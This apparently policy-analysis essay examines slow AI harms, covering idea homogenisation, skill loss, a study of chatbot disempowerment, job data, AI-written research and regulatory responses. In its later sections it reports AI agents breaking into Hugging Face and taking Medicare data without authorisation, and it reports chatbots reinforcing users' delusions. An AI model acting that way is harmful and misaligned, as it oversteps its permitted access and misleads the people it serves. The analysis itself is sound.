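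This matters for correction because a society often needs only one person to think of the right explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people are trying to work out why an office keeps refusing valid benefit claims. Working separately, each has a 10% chance of finding the cause. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Now suppose AI raises each person's chance of being right from 10% to 15% but leads them all to the same idea. The chance that anybody finds the cause then falls from 88% to 15%. If AI led the group to five independent ideas instead, the chance would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, still well below 88%.

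Each of the 20 could truthfully say that AI had improved their work, so an accurate survey would find 20 gains and no losses. This loss is harder to notice than the harm from fine particles, because a patient at least knows about a heart attack, and a hospital records it. When ideas become more alike, there is no injured person to complain, sue or appear in the statistics. Readers might be worse off with a narrower range of stories, but they cannot notice the absence of a story that nobody wrote. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, correction fails at naming, because nobody has had an experience to name as an injury.

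Somebody who compares many people's work, such as a teacher marking 30 essays or a publisher reading submissions, can still notice the similarity. Like an air monitor, they can detect a combined effect that individuals cannot perceive. Institutions could also measure similarity regularly with software, as Doshi and Hauser did, but they would have to decide to do so without waiting for complaints.

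The evidence that AI reduces variety is mixed, however. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed ideas from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from ChatGPT, to more than 800 people from over 40 countries. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas, although the individual ideas were no more creative. The AI ideas in that experiment were added to human ones, whereas all the suggestions in Doshi and Hauser's came from the same model answering similar requests, which makes overlap more likely.

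Greater similarity is not always harmful either. If AI gave each of the 20 people a 90% chance of finding the right cause, the group would do slightly better than before even if they all had the same idea. Li and colleagues' rule about specifying a bad outcome applies here too, because Doshi and Hauser measured similarity but did not show that it left readers or society worse off.

### What short experiments leave unknown about years of use

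Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and even METR's first trial lasted only a few months. Suppose one session with AI reduces a person's unaided skill by 1%. If these losses compound, 100 sessions would leave the person with about 37% of their original skill. If the person recovers fully between sessions, the loss never exceeds 1%. A single-session experiment would have the same result in both cases, and it would need a very large sample to detect a 1% loss.

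The effects could shrink as people learn when to rely on AI and when to practise without it, or grow as tools become more capable. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, a chatbot that participants had to question, and they expect people to learn even less when agents do the whole task. Some lost skills may stop mattering if AI can always do the work. But people who supervise AI need enough skill to recognise its errors, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, or finding mistakes in code.

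Longer studies face practical problems. As people come to depend on AI, researchers will find it harder to recruit participants willing to work without it. In the first pilot study for the Anthropic experiment, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Researchers could instead compare the same people in different settings, but the results are hard to interpret. In a pilot analysis, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so AI might not explain the gap.

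These experiments are even further from measuring gradual disempowerment. Participants lost some skill or accuracy, but none lost influence over an employer or a government. Assigning individuals to use or avoid AI also cannot fully measure a decline in shared knowledge, because people who avoid AI still read what its users write. Researchers would have to assign whole communities to use or avoid AI for years, and few would agree to avoid it.

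## Field records of AI's effects

Many people have used AI for years outside experiments, so records of their use can cover far longer periods and larger groups than experiments do. But these users are not a random sample, and many of the records began only after AI had spread.

### Influence over personal decisions

Anthropic studied whether users of its chatbot, Claude, are giving up control of their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values.

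To protect privacy, AI models sorted the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic would count as mild distortion of reality, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe. The ratings measure *potential* disempowerment, because readers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values or does next.

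Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. Risk varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

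Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers think these figures are too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to the chatbot and say so.

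All these rates are approximate. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because rating even a small share of moderate cases as severe would greatly inflate the low rate of severe cases.

A small rate can still involve many people. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers call a conservative assumption, 0.076% is 76,000 conversations a day. The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so the number of people is harder to work out. It could range from 76,000, if the same people had such a conversation every day, to about 28 million, if each person had only one a year. A doctor or relative might notice somebody in the smaller group, but the larger group would be a clear case of diffuse harm.

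Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, and rose even within the riskiest subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but took several months, so the models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have submitted fewer ratings about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

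Users rated these conversations higher than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but lower than average when they had acted against their values. User feedback may therefore alert a company to advice that people regret, but not to false beliefs they still hold. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers with this model did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

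The study has no non-AI baseline. Friends, horoscopes and advice columns also confirm people's suspicions and tell them to end relationships, but nobody knows how often. The study also measures something narrower than gradual disempowerment, as the researchers acknowledge. A person can hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values, yet still lose all influence over an employer or a government.

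### Missing white-collar jobs

Employment records go back much further. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, projected 33.4 million white-collar jobs from pre-pandemic growth, and actual employment fell 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, short. A lasting slowdown of roughly 0.6 percentage points a year over the seven years since 2019 would account for the whole gap, whether or not AI was involved.

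Irwin and Brown reported that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A general recession cannot explain that contrast. However, the fall began about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have replaced many staff with AI, and it followed a boom in office hiring.

Job advertisements provide some evidence that the problem lies in hiring. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. That average includes both the hiring boom, which may exaggerate the fall, and several years of AI use, which may hide part of it.

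The choice of starting year can reverse the result. Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) says that entry-level postings in New York fell by about 37% between 2022 and 2024. But Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy PwC counted about 11 million early-career postings in its global data for 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018. Both can be true, because the New York figures start at the height of the boom, while PwC's comparison of 2018 with 2025 would miss a fall after the boom.

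The strongest evidence that AI is a cause of falling employment among young workers comes from comparisons within firms, such as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. If higher interest rates were responsible, they should have affected a firm's experienced staff as well as its beginners, but relative employment fell only for the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

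Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which covers 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for staff to build AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment kept rising. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also have been reorganising in other ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate AI's effect.

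The best evidence against large effects on pay and hours comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. In the United States, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than during earlier technological changes.

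These results may be compatible. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation. If their employment falls by 16% and nobody else's changes, the occupation shrinks by only 1.3%, which could easily go unnoticed in an average. The Danish data also end in 2024, before many companies used AI agents. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some American occupations, but nobody has shown how much of the 1.5 million gap is due to AI.

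### Call centres

Chatbots can do much of what call centre workers do, so call centres should be among the first places where AI reduces employment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

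In middle-income countries, call centre employment had tracked other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, call centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has grown. This comparison is better evidence of AI's effect than the call centre trend alone, because a weak economy should have affected both groups. But customers were also moving to apps and websites, which would reduce calls even without AI. The comparison could also understate AI's effect, since other office workers use AI too. If AI cut call centre jobs by 10% and other office jobs by 4%, the difference between them would be only six points.

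Few former call centre workers seem to benefit from the growth elsewhere. Of those who changed jobs, 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Employment has so far not declined in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts employment in the country's wider outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million in 2025 and still growing. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time employees in contact centres and related services, up 4%. Job growth may be weakening, however, since Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) found that hiring had slowed while export revenue continued to rise.

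AI could help explain both this growth and the decline elsewhere. Emma Harrington, an economist interviewed by Fortune (2026), suggested that better handling of language makes it easier to trade labour between countries. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. If work leaves a rich country because AI helps a Filipino agent do it, the rich country's statistics would show a loss and the Philippines' statistics a gain.

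Jamaica has the opposite attribution problem. Outsourcing employment there has fallen by a third in two years, to about 40,000, but the head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). Industry leaders may not want to tell clients that AI could replace outsourced workers, but the hurricane is a serious alternative explanation, and the employment total alone is not enough to determine whether AI contributed.

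Call centres also provide some of the best evidence of benefit. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents still waiting for it served as a comparison group. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents gained most. During unexpected outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests they had learned from its advice.

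### AI-written text and research

Researchers can measure AI's effect on writing fairly well because they have large collections of older text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. It used word frequencies from earlier years to predict how often each word would appear in 2024. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as predicted.

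They then calculated a lower limit for AI use:

Minimum share written with AI = p − q

Here p is the share of abstracts that contain at least one word from a chosen group, and q is the share that would have done so without AI. If the earlier trend puts q at 10% and p is 23%, something must have changed the wording of at least 13% of the abstracts. The real estimate for 2024 was at least 13.5%. This is a minimum because AI can also write abstracts that contain none of the chosen words. AI is very probably the cause, because the change was larger than the one COVID-19 produced and involved words of style rather than subject matter.

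In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a different method to more than a million papers and estimated that AI had modified about 22% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Neither figure measures harm, since a researcher who uses AI to correct their English may make a sound paper easier to read.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring quality. It found that researchers who seemed to have adopted AI later posted considerably more papers. Among AI-assisted papers, complex writing had become a sign of lower quality, reversing the earlier pattern. Editors and readers who use polished prose as a quick test of quality may therefore misjudge papers more often. One benefit was that people using AI-assisted search reached a wider range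 of earlier work, including books and newer or less-cited papers.

Researchers post papers on arXiv, usually before peer review. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the number two years before, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). The previous doubling had taken about seven years. Moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". In May, 404 Media reported that arXiv had decided to ban authors for a year if their papers contained clear evidence that they had not checked an AI's output. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

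Submissions to a preprint server rose to a record 42,152 in October despite a cap on submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total can still rise under the cap if more people submit. The count does not measure how much of the growth is due to AI, because the number of researchers, especially in AI, has grown too. It also gives trivial and important papers equal weight. The cap makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones, since prolific authors may now hold papers back or ask co-authors to submit them.

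The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles published between 2020 and May 2025. It reported in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that the AI share had risen to about half by late 2024 and then levelled off. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of test articles that Graphite had generated with AI. Correcting a reading of 50% for those errors gives (50 − 4.2) / (99.4 − 4.2), or about 48%. The error rates could be much higher for AI articles that people had edited or that newer models had written.

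People do not necessarily read what AI produces. Graphite found that about 86% of the articles in Google's search results were written by people. The number of articles published is therefore a poor measure of epistemic quality.

### Use of human-edited sources

People who get answers from AI may stop visiting and maintaining the sources it learned from. In an early study, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, Reeves, Yin and Simperl compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release and found no fall in readers, page views, edits or editors. But page views grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available, so it may have held back some growth.

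The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers and the popularity of social media. The foundation had first recorded a surge in traffic, mostly from Brazil, but revised its figures after discovering that much of it came from programs disguised as people, which must be excluded to count readers accurately.

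AI summaries in search results could explain part of the fall. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 Americans and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to search pages without one. Google does not add summaries at random, so differences in what people searched for may account for some of the gap. A person who reads an accurate summary of a Wikipedia article still learns something, even though Wikipedia loses a visitor who might have become an editor.

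The evidence that AI caused a decline is stronger for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

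This is close to the mechanism in Acemoglu and his co-authors' model, in which private advice replaces effort that would have added to public knowledge. This does not show that programmers know less. Each may have received a good answer faster, but the next person with the same problem cannot find it in public.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors used the AI for some patients but not for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

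The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. This rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A patient cannot tell that a doctor has missed an adenoma, and any cancer would probably appear years later. In an American study of more than 300,000 colonoscopies, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination. If that relationship held in Poland, a six-point fall in the detection rate would raise the risk by about 20% (1 / 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20).

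The study does not prove that AI made the doctors worse. Nobody assigned patients at random to examinations with or without AI, so the later patients examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find. The records also contain 795 examinations from before AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, including those that used it, so doctors may have been busier in the later period.

The examinations that did use AI give another reason for doubt, because their detection rate was about 25%, lower than the doctors had achieved alone before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection rates. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) combined 44 randomised trials and found average rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The low rate with AI in Poland suggests that patients or working conditions had changed, unless the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it.

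The result still justifies repeating the study for longer and with random assignment. It also differs from what happened with the customer support agents, who kept their gains when the software failed. Those agents had read suggested replies they could remember and reuse, whereas a box drawn around a growth may teach a doctor less about finding the next one. This is only a guess, but it fits the laboratory finding that how people use AI affects whether they learn.

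### What is missing from the records

The colonoscopy study was possible because doctors had agreed on a measure of their work and recorded it before AI arrived. Most of the other losses that worry researchers have no agreed measure, and neither does AI use itself. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (2025), by the US Federal Reserve economists Crane, Green and Soto, found that survey estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from about 5% to 40%, partly because the surveys asked different questions. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring gradual disempowerment by counting the major corporate decisions that AI makes, but someone would first have to define a major decision and persuade companies to disclose whether AI made it.

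Government statistics may adapt slowly. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labour market data are poor at capturing jobs that emerge from new technologies. This could make AI look more harmful than it is, because losses are easy to count in old occupations with established categories, while new kinds of work may be scattered among several categories. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps what American agencies already collect about AI at work, a necessary step towards deciding what to add.

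Comparison groups are becoming harder to find. The Stack Overflow study could use Russian and Chinese sites because ChatGPT was hard to reach there, but both countries now have capable AI systems of their own. People who still avoid AI are likely to differ from users in age, occupation or attitude, and AI may still affect them through the jobs they apply for.

Data on life before AI cannot be collected now if nobody recorded it then. Archives preserve old web pages and abstracts, and payroll firms have old employment data, but nobody recorded how often people in 2019 made up their own minds about a divorce. Privacy can also limit how long records are kept. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so its researchers had to study the trend using conversations that users had chosen to rate.

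A hospital or tax office that has not yet adopted AI can still avoid these gaps by measuring its staff's work for several months, then introducing AI one department at a time and using the others for comparison. If it waits until every department depends on AI, it can still test how well staff work without it, but it will have no earlier record to compare the results with.

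## The record of responses to AI harms

By late 2026, California had sued OpenAI over one sudden incident and Australia had announced a new regulator because of another, although nobody has reported an injury from either. Slow harms have drawn weaker responses, and the strongest of those came after identifiable people, often children, had suffered.

### Two sudden incidents and their aftermath

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and he now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after the company claimed responsibility. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly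 developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The suit calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or disturbs a whole community. Such a claim can cover a pattern of conduct as well as a single event. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". One vivid incident therefore gave the state an opportunity to bring many less famous ones to court, though no court has yet ruled on the claim.

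On 18 June, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Albanese said at the time that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

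On 10 November, about seven weeks later, Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Companies with the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one for a new crime covering companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Albanese as conceding that the breach's direct implications "were minor".

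The size of the harm clearly does not explain this response. The breach had a date and a known culprit, and the government itself was the victim. Ministers were also already preparing national AI standards, so the breach probably strengthened a policy under way, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

Some of the promises are less firm than they sound. The recommendation on incident reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" making it mandatory. New laws might start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

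The Australian case also shows that a sudden harm can go unnoticed. The government learned of the breach three months late, from the company responsible. A duty to report incidents would help with that problem.

### Hiring, chatbots and the quality of information

Governments have so far done more to collect information about AI's effect on hiring than to change what employers do. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether AI or other automation was a cause. But the form covers only layoffs, so it misses jobs that were never advertised. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would also make large companies report posts they had left unfilled because of AI. Those reports would be accurate only if managers knew why they had left a post unfilled and were willing to say so.

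Official statistics do not establish the cause either. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, cite a Bank of Korea study that found a large fall in employment among people under 30, nearly all of it in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, and South Korea's young population was shrinking anyway.

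Governments have done more about dependence on chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When the companies know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Draft rules that China published in December 2025 went further, requiring companies to look for signs of emotional dependence and to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. These rules deal with continuous exposure, so lawmakers can evidently write rules for a chronic harm.

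Individual deaths, however, did much to bring the subject to officials' attention. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) describes talks between Bonta and OpenAI's chief executive after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. A suicide is an acute event with a grieving family, even if months of conversation came before it.

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They also argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing users' delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida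 had sued in June, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers and that they use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. That average could include a small group of heavy users. If 98% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 2% for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. The lawsuits focus on conversations that go badly wrong, so they would do little for a healthy adult who gradually stops making decisions without a chatbot, the kind of change Sharma and colleagues tried to measure.

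Rules on the quality of information mostly require labels. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic content and disclose deepfakes. A label can help somebody judge one image, but it does not limit how much unreliable material people encounter. No government has set a target for how reliable its citizens' information should be.

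### What the law counts as an incident

Laws that make AI companies report incidents could help governments notice slow harms, but most define incidents in terms of events. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers have since amended it to follow California's wording closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

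| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
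| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours |

The European definition covers the most slow harm because its clause on fundamental rights sets no minimum number of victims. An AI recruitment tool that discriminated against women for a year could count even if no single rejection stood out. But in May 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027. The clause also does not cover slow harms that breach no fundamental right, such as when an employer simply hires fewer graduates because of AI or a chatbot makes its users' opinions more alike.

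The American definitions are much narrower. Suppose poor AI advice costs a million people $2,000 each. The $2 billion total exceeds California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, but the law counts only damage to or loss of property from a single incident, so these losses would not qualify. A decline in hiring, users' dependence on chatbots and a loss of shared knowledge would fall outside the law for the same reasons.

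Even the attack on Hugging Face does not clearly meet the California definition, since it injured nobody. It would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers evidently had physical disasters in mind, and their definition leaves out some sudden harms as well as the slow ones.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI reaches further. Companies that sign it must always assess four "systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also directs them to consider others, such as risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. Those examples cover much of what people fear from chatbot dependence, poorer shared knowledge and gradual disempowerment.

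But each company largely decides for itself whether such a risk is serious enough to manage. For reporting, the code uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. A company might therefore study dependence before releasing a model but have no duty to tell anyone if dependence doubled over the next three years.

### Company policies without a trigger for slow harm

The leading AI companies' safety policies work mainly through thresholds. Each company promises to add safeguards or withhold a model if tests show that it has a dangerous capability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that these policies have no explicit triggers for several harms that cross categories, including psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable groups through sustained use.

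Two AI companies have taken partial steps to address diffuse harms. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities in April 2025, but in October it promised to test whether new models encourage emotional reliance. Both companies' tests examine a model's behaviour rather than its effects on users' lives, so a model that slightly weakened the judgement of millions of people over several years could pass.

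Mengesha explains the gap as another case of Olson's collective action problem, in which companies rather than victims fail to act. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. Their contributions collapsed when they did not know how much was needed, even though they understood the stakes. Companies might hold back in the same way because nobody knows at what point a loss of human influence would become irreversible.

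Mengesha proposes a public register of plans in which companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. They might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Most of the proposed scenarios are crises, but a plan could also take effect when a harm that builds up gradually reaches a set threshold. For instance, a company could promise to change its chatbot if the share of users with signs of dependence doubled within a year. It would have to start measuring that share before the increase began.

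### Why incident databases undercount slow harm

Researchers often use databases of AI incidents to judge which harms are growing. One of the largest, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers media reports and sorts them automatically. Qiao and colleagues report that it recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, a rate of roughly 6,900 a year. Part of the increase may reflect greater media interest in AI or changes in how the OECD collects reports.

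The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so in principle it could cover a slow harm. But journalists usually need a specific event to report. Suppose a chatbot gradually harms a million people and the media report one case in every 100,000. The database gains ten records, the same number it would gain from ten small deepfake scams that each made the local news. It may gain none if the harm consists of jobs that employers never created.

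Relying on incident counts can distort priorities. Qiao and colleagues rate crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks, partly because of incident counts. They describe the effects of AI on employment, education and judgement as "limited current harm" that accumulates over time. They may be right, but the counts would look much the same if those slow effects were already large, so a low count is not evidence that the effects are small. Qiao and colleagues do recommend long-term monitoring for such risks, which would avoid this problem.

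Records of sudden harm have gaps too. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Age limits and lawsuits over social media

The best counterexample to premise 3 is the response to social media's effects on young people. The alleged harm is chronic and has many possible causes, and no single disaster defined it. Even so, by the end of 2026 the response included a national age limit in Australia, jury verdicts in two American states and a settlement worth up to $18 billion.

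Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, but for years few governments did much about its effects on teenagers. Several individual events then drew attention to the harms of social media. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in 2017 after viewing a lot of material about self-harm, and in 2022 a coroner found that the material had contributed to her death. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected girls' body image. In 2023 dozens of American states sued Meta, which owns both platforms.

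Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024), which blamed smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among the young, also helped bring about Australia's age limit for social media. The wife of Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, read it and urged him to act. He proposed a state age limit, newspapers and parents' groups campaigned for a national one, and Parliament passed it eight months after the book appeared. Since December 2025, ABC News reports, children under 16 may not hold accounts on popular platforms. The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, but that figure does not show whether children are better off.

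Australia acted while researchers were still arguing about general causation. Haidt pointed out that depression among teenagers rose in several countries as smartphones spread. But in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

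Experiments suggest a small effect, at least in adults. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the average effect can be small even when a minority is seriously harmed, and neither study was designed to identify the children most at risk. Australia acted before the question was settled, probably mainly because the supposed victims were children, whom governments often protect on weaker evidence than they require for adults.

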